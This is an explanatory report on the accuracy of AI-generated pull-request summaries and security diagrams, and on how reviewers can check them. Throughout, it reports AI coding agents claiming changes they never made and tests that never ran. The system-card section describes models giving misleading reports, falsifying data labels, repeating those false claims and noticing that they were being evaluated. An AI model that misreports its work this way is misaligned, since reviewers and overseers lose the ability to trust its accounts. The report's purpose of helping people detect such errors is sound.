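# Agent-generated security-review diagrams and pull-request summaries: how accurate they are and how people should review them

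## What the generated summaries and diagrams are, and what accuracy means for them

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to carry out a task described in ordinary language. It edits a code base, submits the change to people for approval, and usually writes the explanation of the change too. Other AI tools summarise the change for the reviewer, or draw diagrams of the software for security engineers, who need to see where data goes and who can reach it. The people who approve the change or the design rely partly on this material.

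### Pull requests, diffs and security reviews

Developers who share a code base keep one agreed main version and do new work on separate copies, or branches. To get that work into the main version, a developer opens a pull request (PR). GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a PR proposes the merge and gives colleagues a place to discuss it first. GitLab calls this a "merge request". The main part of a PR is the diff, the exact lines that the change adds, removes or edits. Even a one-line diff can create a serious security problem, for example by replacing an admin page's test for "is an administrator" with a test for "is logged in", which lets any logged-in customer open the page.

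The reviewer, often a colleague or the project's maintainer, has several things to read before approving a pull request. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists them by tab: the description and discussion on one, automated test and build results on another, the diff on a third, and code-scanning alerts on a fourth. The description is therefore on a separate tab from the diff it explains, and the reviewer decides how much time to spend on each.

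In a security review, reviewers examine a design or a change before release to find ways to attack it. For a design, security engineers use threat modelling, in which they draw the system, mark where trust changes and list what an attacker could do to each part. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* starts before the drawing, with a record of what the system does for the business and how users and other systems interact with it. The security engineer therefore reads design documents, a diagram and a list of threats, sometimes before any code exists.

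Reviewers of a code change examine its diff, and AI tools now do this too. GitLab's *Security Review Agent*, a beta product, reads a merge request's diff with its surrounding context and comments on the lines where it finds a flaw. When it finds none, it sets its reviewer state to "approve", although its findings do not count toward the project's approval policies. The "approve" state shows only that one tool found no flaws, and the change may still be unsafe.

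### Text that explains a change

The first kind of generated summary is the description that an agent writes for its own PR, as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent does. According to GitHub's *Application card*, a user gives the agent a task through an issue (a written request or bug report), a PR comment or a chat. The agent combines the request with other relevant context into a prompt for the language model, then works in its own temporary environment, where it can edit files and run tests. After its first run, it updates the PR description with the changes it made and may add a note about resources it could not reach. Because the agent writes the description in the same session as the code, the description can draw on the request, the files the agent opened and the test output. A reviewer who wants to see that history has to open the session log, which is linked in each of the agent's commit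 messages.

A reviewer-side tool works from a finished change that it did not help write. CodeRabbit, a commercial review product, posts a comment called a walkthrough. The walkthrough groups the changed files and describes each group in one plain-language row, so a PR that changes one source file and 27 translation files gets two rows. If the PR references an issue, the tool also compares the change with the issue's requirements. An optional section, off by default, lists the files the tool ignored and the extra context it used.

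Copilot's pull request summaries fall somewhere between the two. The PR's author often requests the summary, but the tool works from the raw diffs and has no session to draw on. It writes an overview paragraph and a list of key changes, each linked to the relevant lines. GitHub documents several limits. The tool excludes any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines, and in large PRs GitHub has seen it cover the first 30 files and omit the rest. It does not update the summary when the author pushes new commits, and it ignores any text already in the description.

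Readers cannot tell these texts apart by their position on the page. CodeRabbit writes its short summary into the PR description by default, the same field that an authoring agent fills. In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024) examined 18,256 PRs with partly AI-written descriptions and found that developers often added their own text there too. A second tool's review is not necessarily independent of the authoring agent's description. GitHub says Copilot's code reviewer can include the PR's title and body in its prompt, so the prompt may contain a false statement from the authoring agent.

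### Diagrams, and how text becomes a picture

Security engineers mostly work from data-flow diagrams. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines four kinds of element and the trust boundary. An external entity is a person or system outside the owner's direct control, a process receives data and changes or redirects it, a data store keeps data, and a data flow is the movement of data between any of these. A trust boundary is a line showing where data passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees.

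A diagram of a clinic's booking system might show the patient's browser, an external entity, on the left. An arrow labelled "name and preferred time" runs from the browser to the booking service, a process, and a second arrow labelled "appointment" runs from the service to the appointments database, a data store. The trust boundary, a dashed line, falls between the browser and the service because the clinic runs the service and the database but doesn't control what a patient's machine sends. A security engineer would start at this boundary, asking how the service verifies the sender's identity and what happens if the "preferred time" field contains a database command.

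GitLab staff draft such diagrams with an in-house Threat Model Agent, which asks them about the feature and then produces a document with a data-flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* requires the feature's own team to check the draft against how the feature works, delete false threats and add missed ones before the application-security team reviews it. This first check matters because much of the agent's information comes from what people tell it. If an engineer forgets that a reporting job also reads the database, a diagram that matches the conversation exactly will still omit that data flow.

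Other tools accept different inputs. STRIDE GPT, an open-source program named after a standard list of six classes of threat, can generate the diagram from a written description, an uploaded picture or the code itself. AWS Security Agent, from Amazon's cloud business, accepts source code, design documents or both, and AWS says the choice determines how the analysis runs. AWS's *Review threats from a threat model* describes the result as a written overview with a table of components, a list of trust boundaries and an account of each data flow. The design-review agent in Box's *Big Cybersecurity Bet #4* also produces a written analysis, using requirements documents, existing diagrams, meeting notes and chat threads. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a review at that AI company based on a design document and an index of internal knowledge.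 A written overview makes the same assertions as a diagram and can be wrong in the same ways. Both are limited by their input, since design documents describe the system as planned, and code describes it as built but often omits the settings used in production.

A sequence diagram shows the order of events. Each component has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines, read from top to bottom, represent messages. CodeRabbit generates one when a PR affects how components interact, for instance through calls from one service to another. The diagram is useful for seeing what happens when a patient books an appointment, but less useful for finding out who else can read the database, because it shows only particular runs through the system and omits any route outside them.

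In all these products that draw diagrams, the language model writes the diagram as text. CodeRabbit, GitLab's agent and STRIDE GPT all use Mermaid, a small language in which the line `browser -- preferred time --> service` stands for two boxes and a labelled arrow. GitHub's *Creating diagrams* confirms that pull requests display this text as a picture, and GitHub's *Include diagrams in your Markdown files with Mermaid* (2022) explains that the site passes the raw text to Mermaid.js, a program that draws the picture in the reader's browser. Mermaid.js needs text that follows the rules of the language, but it has no access to the system being described, so it draws an invented service the same way as a real one. In STRIDE GPT, a user can edit the Mermaid text and confirm the diagram. The tool then includes it in later prompts as the authoritative model of the system, so any mistake the user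 overlooked becomes a premise of the threat analysis.

### Four tests of accuracy

In an accurate summary or diagram, every assertion is true, nothing important is missing, readers can trace each assertion to evidence, and any uncertainty is marked.

Some claims are harder to verify than others. For example, an agent might describe its PR in three sentences that contain four kinds of claim: "Limits login attempts to five a minute, so attackers can no longer guess passwords at speed. All tests pass. Support asked for this."

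| Kind of claim | In the example | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The diff | The change adds a limit of five attempts a minute | The changed lines |
| Behaviour | Attackers can no longer guess passwords at speed | Running the software, or following every route to the password check, including code outside the diff |
| Checks performed | All tests pass | The log of a test run on the final version of the change |
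| Intent | Support asked for this | The issue, or the person who made the request |

The claim about the diff can be right while the claim about behaviour is wrong. If the clinic's mobile app logs patients in by a separate route, the limit exists but attackers can use that route to avoid it. A claim about checks needs a record of the run, which some makers supply. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes a coding agent that cites terminal logs and test outputs for the steps it took. Such a log shows that the tests ran and passed, but not whether any of them tried a sixth login. A tool given only the diff has to guess at intent, because changed lines seldom record who wanted them or why.

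Most of a diagram is claims about behaviour, since an arrow means that data moves in that direction. But the position of a trust boundary depends on who controls each part of the system, which the code may not show.

The second test is whether a summary or diagram leaves out anything important. Folding 27 translation files into one line is harmless, but omitting a permission check may not be. GitLab gives an example from its own product, a link between GitLab's servers and an agent program in a customer's computing cluster. One version of the diagram has five components and five labelled arrows. A second version has a single arrow, by which the agent "talks to" GitLab. GitLab says the second version is not wrong, but that nobody could deduce many detailed threats from it. A tool can also report success despite an omission. The release notes for version 0.20 of STRIDE GPT describe a file-sampling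 fault that dropped two of six services from the analysis plan for one test application, and the tool still reported the run as complete.

To pass the third test, an output needs evidence links, which point from a claim or drawn element to the code, configuration or test result that supports it. Copilot's summaries link their bullets to lines, and AWS attaches source file paths to each threat. Some links are more useful than others. Earlier versions of STRIDE GPT gave every threat within a subsystem the same three files, while the current version compares each quoted piece of code with the file on disk before it records the threat. This comparison catches invented quotations, but the reader still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim. A statement or drawn element is an unsupported claim if nothing in the code or test record supports it, even if it later turns out to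 be true.

The last test is whether a reader can tell firm knowledge from guesswork. Apache Magpie, an open-source framework of agent tools for project maintainers, tags each claim in its own threat model: "documented" if it appears in a maintainer-written file, "maintainer" if someone in a named role confirmed it on the record, "assumption" if it is a cautious default that nobody has ratified, and "inferred" if it was read from the code or from the absence of a feature. The project forbids anyone to close a vulnerability report on the basis of an inferred claim. AWS's overview lists the assumptions the agent made, which serves a similar purpose more coarsely. STRIDE GPT now marks the parts of a system that it skipped or failed to analyse. Previously, a crash looked the same as a clean result.

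### Precision and recall

Precision and recall express the first two tests as numbers. Precision is the share of an output's claims that are true, and recall is the share of what is really there that the output includes. Suppose an AI tool draws GitLab's cluster link, which has five real data flows, and produces four arrows, three real and one invented. Its precision is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, and its recall is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. The single-arrow version has 100 percent precision and 20 percent recall if its vague arrow counts as a match. For a detector, such as a program that flags false summaries, precision is the share of flagged summaries that are actually false, and recall is the share of false summaries that it flags.

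Every arrow counts equally in both numbers, but a security engineer would give some arrows more weight than others. Only one of the five flows crosses from the customer's cluster into GitLab's servers, and GitLab's guide places the typical threats at such crossings. Yet omitting that arrow lowers recall no more than omitting an internal one.

Computing either number requires a ground truth, which is the correct answer to compare the output against. The PR already contains the ground truth for claims about the diff, but for a diagram, someone who knows the system usually has to work out the real components and flows by hand, and two experts may draw them at different levels of detail. This is probably one reason researchers have measured the error rates of PR summaries directly, while much of the evidence on security diagrams comes from related tasks.

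## How errors enter a well-written summary or a tidy diagram

A language model writes a summary by repeatedly adding a word that is likely to come next, given its prompt and the text so far. The prompt may include an abandoned plan as well as the final diff, or it may lack an important settings file, but the model still produces a finished paragraph or diagram. Several common causes of error leave signs that a reader can learn to recognise.

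### Text that describes an earlier version

An authoring agent often plans its work before it edits files, and the plan stays in its prompt while it works. Suppose the clinic's agent plans to limit login attempts on both the website and the mobile app. It edits the code for both, then reverts the mobile edit because the app no longer builds. When it writes the PR description, its prompt contains one clear sentence about limiting logins on both and a long, messy record of the reverted edit. The agent may then describe a mobile limit that does not exist.

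*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) sorts mismatches in agent-authored PRs into eight types, the most common being a claim of a change that the agent never made. The study compared finished descriptions with diffs, so its data cannot confirm that such claims were left over from the agent's plan. A reader can suspect this when the description closely repeats the wording of the task or mentions a part of the system that has no file in the diff. An empty diff or a phrase such as "I'm starting to work on it" is a more obvious sign.

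An accurate description can also go out of date before someone approves the change. Suppose a reviewer asks for a limit of ten login attempts instead of five. The agent pushes a commit with the new number, but the description still gives the old one. Copilot's summaries can go out of date this way. An outdated diagram may have worse consequences. If a late commit sends appointment data to an outside billing company, the old diagram still shows no data leaving the clinic. A reader can compare the date of the latest commit with the date of the last edit to the description or diagram. A long review discussion followed by several new commits is another sign that either may be out of date.

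### Missing context and misread code

The effect of a change often depends on code or settings outside the diff, and a model given only the diff can still describe them confidently. For example, a summary might include "limits login attempts by default" when a production setting switches the limiter off. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, found this pattern repeatedly in model-written text about code changes. They could not tell from the diff whether one output was right, because that depended on whether `False` was the default for a setting called `unbound_dimensions`, and the diff did not show the default.

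Phrases such as "by default", "everywhere" and "no longer possible" are useful signs of an unsupported claim, because a few changed lines can rarely prove them. The context a tool lacks may even be in the PR itself, as when Copilot's summary tool skips a very long file. Text inside the reviewed code can also distort what a tool writes about it.

More context helps only if the model follows the data through it correctly. Finding out whether a patient's phone number reaches a log file requires connecting each line that sets a value with the later lines that use it. Programmers call these connections def-use chains. The master's thesis *Code Comprehension in LLMs* (Hiremath, 2026) tested one small model, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, on Kotlin snippets of increasing complexity. The tasks ranged from finding where a variable gets its value to building whole chains and predicting the program's output.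 The model did worse on more complex snippets, and def-use chains remained difficult under all four styles of prompt. Of the complexity measures, the number of lines of code was most consistently associated with worse results.

Better-known models have had similar trouble. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and two models they could retrain, CodeLlaMA and Jam, on Java and C/C++ code. The models did well at coding tasks, including summarizing code, but poorly at producing data-flow graphs and call graphs, which map the calls between functions. Extra training on such tasks improved results only on the simple ones. A good prose summary is therefore weak evidence that a model can trace how data moves through a program.

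Both studies apply to security diagrams only by analogy. The researchers used pieces of code rather than whole systems, and models older or smaller than those in current agents. Current agents can also run conventional analysis programs instead of tracing the code themselves. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it still makes sense for readers to start by checking the arrows that depend on long or complicated code. *ETF* (2024), an earlier paper on detecting errors in code summaries, also lists complex logic as a frequent cause of errors, along with misread entities.

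### Components that such systems usually have

Many published architecture diagrams put a gateway between the browser and the internal services. A model trained on them may draw the same gateway for the clinic, even though the clinic's browser traffic goes straight to the booking service. Gateways often check identities and limit traffic, so a security engineer who sees one in the diagram may wrongly rule out several threats.

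The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from text about code. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java change after which a program no longer waits for the result when it fetches a user record. The model's review comment warned of SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in ordinary input, and recommended a standard defence. But the diff neither built nor changed a database query. The advice is hard to dismiss at a glance because it would suit many changes that look up a user by ID.

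An experiment on code summaries supports the same conclusion. In *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Wan, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered the meaning of code samples and asked models to summarise the results. The share of summaries with errors rose from 17 to 97 percent for one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model may have described what such code normally does and missed the alteration. The researchers designed the alterations to provoke errors, so 97 percent is not an everyday rate. The experiment also used summaries of existing code, which are only an analogy for diagrams and summaries of changes.

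A generic name is often the best sign of an error in a diagram. If most boxes have the project's own names, such as `booking-service` and `appointments-db`, a box called "API Gateway" or "Auth Service" is worth checking against the code and configuration. An "encrypted" label with no link to evidence is worth checking in the same way.

### Detail removed to keep a diagram legible

A diagram with sixty crossing arrows is hard to read, so people ask for a simpler one, and the model merges boxes to produce it. Suppose it merges a clinic's booking service, reporting job and nightly backup into one box called "Backend", and the appointments database and a storage company's servers into another called "Storage". In the full diagram, an arrow from the backup job to the storage company showed the only flow of patient data out of the clinic's control. In the simpler version, that flow is part of an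 ordinary arrow from "Backend" to "Storage", and the trust boundary it crossed is no longer shown.

Collective names such as "backend", "services" and "storage" are signs of this kind of merging. Arrows without a data label are another sign, as are two-way arrows, which don't show what travels in each direction. A reader can also compare the number of boxes with the number of services the team deploys. A large gap may be harmless, but someone needs to find out what the merged boxes contain.

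### Tests that never ran

"All tests pass" is common in PR descriptions, so a model can easily produce it whether or not the session contains a test run that supports it. Sometimes the session contains only a partial run. Suppose the agent's temporary environment has no database. The test program skips the one test that needs it, reports "41 passed, 1 skipped" and finishes without an error. The skipped test tries a sixth login, so the new limit is untested. In other sessions, the agent runs the tests, then makes another edit without rerunning them.

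The reader can start by checking that there is a test log, then confirm that it belongs to the latest commit and look at the number of skipped tests. "Tests should pass" usually means the writer has no result to report.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest flagship model, includes a test of misleading final messages in coding tasks. The test covers false claims that the model completed an action, verified its work, had access to a tool, or still had work running in the background. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, but no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The results are good evidence that the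 newer model misreports less, but they do not show how often an ordinary pull-request description is false, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran the tests without its standard instructions against it.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behave in normal work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new ending. An automated monitor found low-severity problems in 13.62 percent of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These problems include overstated confidence and overclaimed success, but also other kinds of misbehaviour, so neither percentage is a rate of false reports. OpenAI judged the behaviour from the models' written reasoning, and it found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal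 misbehaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore be a drop in detection.

The same document reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the evaluators asked follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rate, because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Labelling data is also different from describing a PR. But the follow-up answers show why a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent ran the tests needs to see the test log, since the agent's own answer may also be false.

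Anthropic has measured how often its models summarise their own coding work dishonestly, which is closer to the case of a PR description. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the rate was 4.6 percent for that model and 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand, and the high rate for the older model suggests that Anthropic, like OpenAI, used tasks that provoke the behaviour. The fall between the two models is probably more informative than either rate.

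### How often models misdescribe a code change

Researchers call model output a hallucination when it conflicts with the input or has no support in it. Liu and colleagues had three models write commit messages for 268 code changes and review comments for 264 others, then labelled all 1,596 outputs by hand to count hallucinations. A commit message is a short description of one saved change, so it resembles a PR summary. A review comment points out a problem, so the results for comments apply to summaries only by analogy. The researchers also counted outputs as hallucinations if they contradicted themselves, copied the input or failed to do the task. They labelled an output "unsure" when they could not tell whether it was a hallucination, often because the answer lay outside the diff.

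| Model | Commit messages: hallucination | Commit messages: unsure | Review comments: hallucination | Review comments: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 19.5% | 5.6% | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 14.2% | 15.3% | 42.8% | 43.2% |

Most of the hallucinations in commit messages misrepresented the code. One message described a fix for "protocol version 3", although the new line of code applied only to versions below 3. If all the "unsure" commit messages were also wrong, the error rate would be between 25.1 and 38.0 percent, depending on the model.

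In a first trial round of labelling, the two annotators' agreement was only 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They refined their guidelines and discussed their disagreements before labelling the rest. A reviewer who finds it hard to tell whether a summary is accurate has the same difficulty as these annotators, who each had at least five years' experience in the field.

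These rates do not apply directly to current coding agents. The researchers trained three small models for the two tasks and left out commercial models because of cost. The models also worked from the diff, while an agent can open other files and run the code. Still, the study shows that a model can make serious mistakes about a change even when it has the diff.

### Why fluent wording is no guide

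People who are guessing often hesitate or write vaguely, so readers are used to treating a clear, specific sentence as a sign of knowledge. That habit misleads them when they read generated text. The model learned to write clearly from an enormous amount of text and can do so whether or not a claim is true of the particular code base. An agent can write "The limit applies to all login routes" after reading every route or after reading only one.

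A solid arrow in a Mermaid diagram also looks the same whether the connection came from a configuration file or from a guess. A team could tell the model to use dotted arrows for guesses, but this works only if the model correctly identifies which connections it guessed.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence gives a better warning of hallucination than its prose. They calculated confidence scores from the numbers that a model assigns to each word, which readers of the finished text don't see. A score from Llama 3.1 separated hallucinations from sound output only weakly, reaching 0.57 for review comments and 0.60 for commit messages on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were also inconsistent between models. When the researchers combined several signals for commit messages, higher confidence went with correct output in Qwen2.5 but with hallucination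 in Llama 3.1.

In one of their examples, a code change added a third value, `false`, to a function call that already included `tlsClientConfig`. Qwen2.5's comment recommended passing `tlsClientConfig` to the function, which both the old and the new code already did. The confidence scores for the familiar names were high, while the new value had almost no influence on the comment. Correct file and function names in a summary are therefore poor evidence that the summary describes the change.

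Resemblance to human writing is not much help in judging accuracy either. CCT5's review comments shared slightly more words with human-written comments than the other models' did, but they also had the highest hallucination rate.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they give the reviewer nothing to search for. If a summary wrongly mentions a limit on mobile logins, the reviewer can search the diff for the limit and see that it isn't there. But when a summary leaves out a change to the permission check, the reviewer has to read the diff closely enough to find the change independently, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Checking a five-sentence summary for false claims takes about five checks, but checking it for omissions means going through every changed file.

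A missing arrow in a diagram looks the same whether the data flow doesn't exist or the tool missed it. If there is no arrow between a clinic's database and an outside company, it may be that no data passes between them, or that the tool never read the export job. A simplified diagram also looks clear and complete, so readers have little reason to look for more.

Studies of hallucination mostly don't cover omissions. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues define a hallucinated comment as one with at least one claim that the diff does not directly support. This definition covers precision but not recall, so a summary that consists only of "Adds a limit on login attempts" would pass even if the same PR also let every logged-in patient open other patients' records.

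Readers can spot omissions only by comparing the summary or diagram with what it describes. One sign is a changed file that the summary doesn't account for, especially if the file's name contains a word such as "auth", "permission" or "config". For a diagram, the equivalent is a deployed service, scheduled job or outside supplier that has no box.

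## Judging whether a pull-request summary matches the code

To find out how often PR descriptions are wrong, Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with diffs for 23,247 PRs by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. There were too many to read by hand, so the researchers wrote a rule to score every PR and tested it on 600 that they had labelled themselves.

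The PRs come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. Gong and colleagues used the part that covers 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They kept only closed PRs for the six most common types of task, from projects with either of two permissive licences. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, date the agent PRs in that part to between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results describe agents that are more than a year old.

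### A score built from length, file types and task labels

The score is a weighted sum of three parts:

s = 0.3 · scope + 0.4 · file type + 0.3 · task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the PR changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the description's wording suits the PR's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence of a mismatch. The total runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged every PR that scored below 0.61.

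Because of these weights, the rule mainly tests whether the description mentions kinds of file that did not change. Suppose the clinic's agent writes "Limits login attempts and adds tests", but the diff contains no test file. If the description gets 0 for file type and full marks for the rest, it scores 0.60 and the rule flags it. A description that gets 0 only for scope, because it is far too short for the change, scores 0.70 and passes, as does one that gets 0 only for task type.

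To set the threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 PRs as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was 0.892 out of 1, far higher than in the trial round of Liu and colleagues, whose annotators had the harder job of judging whether a text contained any hallucination. Gong and colleagues then chose the threshold with the best F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. When calculating F1, they counted partially aligned PRs as aligned, so the flag is meant only for clear mismatches.

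### How many PRs the rule flagged

The rule flagged 406 PRs, or 1.7 percent. The table gives the results by agent and the share of PRs that the projects accepted. The last row is recalculated from the published counts.

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Share flagged | Acceptance of flagged PRs | Acceptance of other PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
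| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 20,572 | 172 | 0.8% | 62.2% | 82.5% |

Codex wrote 72 percent of the PRs, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex's. A simple average of the five agents' rates would be about 3 percent. Claude Code's rate is based on two flagged PRs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 3.3 percent. The ranking of the agents is more reliable than the exact rates, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied the threshold between 0.55 and 0.65.

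The share of PRs the rule flagged also varied by type of task. It flagged 4.0 percent of chores (routine maintenance), 3.5 percent of refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 2.1 percent of bug fixes. The rates for new features, documentation and tests were between 1.0 and 1.5 percent. For Copilot, the rule flagged 13.7 percent of test PRs and 13.2 percent of refactorings.

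### The kinds of mismatch

The researchers labelled another 374 flagged PRs, bringing the total to 974. Of these, 432 had a partial or clear mismatch. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight mismatch types, and two annotators refined it and sorted the 432 PRs by hand.

In 45.4 percent of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which the researchers call "phantom changes". In another 22.0 percent, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8 percent it contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The other five types make up the remaining 14 percent or so.

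The most common type of mismatch varied by agent and by kind of pull request. Phantom changes made up 74.0 percent of Copilot's mismatches. Understated scope was the most common type for Cursor (52.8 percent), Codex (41.9 percent) and Devin (41.0 percent), though placeholders were nearly as common for Codex (39.8 percent). Phantom changes were also the most common type in test PRs (55 percent) and bug fixes (53.5 percent), while understated scope was the most common in refactorings (40.5 percent).

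Phantom changes are probably overrepresented here, and omissions probably make up more of all mismatches than the reported 22.0 percent. More than a third of the 974 labelled PRs were in the group only because the rule had flagged them, and the rule is good at catching a description that mentions tests when no test file changed but poor at catching omissions. If the clinic's agent writes three good paragraphs about a booking feature and leaves out a one-line change to the permission check, all three parts of the score stay high.

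### Why 1.7 percent is not an error rate

The rule uses the length of the description, its vocabulary and the types of file in the diff. It never runs the program or follows its logic. Suppose the clinic's agent adds a function called `validate_time` that accepts any text, and writes "Input is now validated" in the description. The description can get a perfect score because it has a suitable length, sounds like a new feature and mentions no file type missing from the diff. The booking form would still accept database commands in the "preferred time" field.

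The rule is a rough test of claims about the diff and provides no evidence on behaviour, checks or intent. Gong and colleagues describe the score as a proxy that may miss subtle mismatches and may penalise short, accurate descriptions.

Liu and colleagues found hallucination rates of 14 to 22 percent in commit messages, roughly ten times the 1.7 percent figure. They tested small models without an agent's tools, but much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined an error. Liu and colleagues' stricter definition counts a description with nine true sentences and one false one as a hallucination, while the rule behind the 1.7 percent figure would usually accept it.

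### Correcting for the rule's own mistakes

The rule also makes mistakes on the clear mismatches it is meant to catch. On the 600 hand-labelled PRs, its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed nearly half of the real mismatches. As a rough correction, 74.2 percent of the 406 flagged PRs, or about 301, should be real mismatches. If those are 54.8 percent of all real mismatches, the total is 301 ÷ 0.548, or about 550, which is 2.4 percent of the 23,247 PRs.

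Even this figure is unreliable, because the 600 PRs were not a random sample. The researchers stratified them by agent, task type and score range, taking set numbers from each group. The published precision and recall are consistent with the rule flagging 23 PRs correctly and 8 wrongly, and missing 19 mismatches. On those counts, it flagged 31 of the 600, or 5.2 percent, three times the share it flagged in the full collection. Having too many flagged PRs in the sample overrepresents the rule's successes relative to its misses, so the recall of 0.548 is probably too high and the corrected rate of 2.4 percent too low.

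A different correction starts from the PRs that the rule passed. In the sample, 19 of these 569 PRs were mismatches, or 3.3 percent. If the same share applies to the 22,841 PRs it passed in the full collection, it missed about 763 mismatches. Adding the 301 gives a total of 1,064, or 4.6 percent of all PRs. This estimate may instead be too high, because the sample may contain too many PRs that scored just above the threshold and too many from error-prone agents such as Copilot, either of which would inflate the 3.3 percent.

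The same 600 labels support an estimate of 2.4 percent or 4.6 percent, depending on which number carries over to the full collection. Choosing between them requires knowing the share that each group contributed to the sample. The recall is also uncertain because it is based on only 42 real mismatches. Even for a simple random sample of that size, the 95 percent interval would run from about 40 to 69 percent. The researchers also chose the threshold using labelled data, which tends to inflate the results on that data. Splitting the data five ways gave an average threshold of 0.606, close to the one they used, but a stable threshold does not prove that the recall would be the same on new PRs.

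### Do reviewers reject mismatched PRs?

Gong and colleagues report that projects accepted 28.3 percent of flagged PRs, compared with 80.0 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot's PRs, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers notice false descriptions and turn the PRs down. Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged PRs, and projects accepted only eight of those (3.4 percent). Without Copilot's PRs, the gap shrinks from about 52 percentage points to 20, with projects accepting 107 of 172 flagged PRs (62.2 percent) and 82.5 percent of the others.

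Part of the original gap exists because projects accept Copilot PRs less often in general. If they had accepted each agent's flagged PRs at the same rate as its other PRs, the flagged group's acceptance rate would have been about 69 percent. The mix of agents therefore explains about 11 of the 52 points. Most of the rest comes from the difference within Copilot's PRs, where projects accepted 59.4 percent of the unflagged ones and 3.4 percent of the flagged ones.

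Unfinished work may explain that collapse. Gong and colleagues list an empty diff and a "[WIP]" (work in progress) tag among the signs of a mismatch for reviewers to look for. If an agent opens a PR with a plan and then stops, the description lists changes that don't exist, and the maintainers close the PR because there is nothing to merge. The unfinished work would then cause both the mismatch and the rejection, even if the text didn't mislead any reviewer or put them off. This would be consistent with phantom changes making up 74.0 percent of Copilot's mismatches, but the published data don't show how many of its flagged PRs had empty diffs.

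Among the other four agents, only Codex had a statistically significant gap, 62.5 against 87.2 percent. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code are in the same direction but could easily be chance. Gong and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the amount of changed code and the number of files. Flagged PRs still had lower acceptance, so the link is probably not just a side effect of large changes or weak agents. But the regression didn't measure whether the work was finished or the code was good, and a careless run may well produce both bad code and a bad description.

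The finding on delay is weaker still. PRs flagged by the rule took 55.8 hours to merge on average, about 3.5 times the 16.0 hours for unflagged ones. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged PRs that were merged, and its figures average about 34 hours. The other three would each have had to take about five weeks to bring the overall mean to 55.8. Flagged PRs merged faster than unflagged ones for Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, but this means little because those agents had only eight, five and one flagged PRs, respectively. Codex was again the only agent with a significant difference, at 38.6 hours for flagged PRs and 5.7 for unflagged ones.

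A long wait doesn't necessarily mean extra work. Gong and colleagues describe the delay as about 40 wasted hours per PR, but flagged PRs received fewer reviews (0.42 against 0.74 on average) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). Although these differences are tiny by the usual statistical standards, they don't suggest that reviewers worked harder on flagged PRs, some of which may have just sat in a queue.

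Projects merged 115 of the flagged PRs and rejected 291. The merged ones matter more to someone worried about approving a change based on a false description. The study does not establish whether the people who merged them noticed the mismatch and judged it harmless, or missed it.

### Studies that measure resemblance

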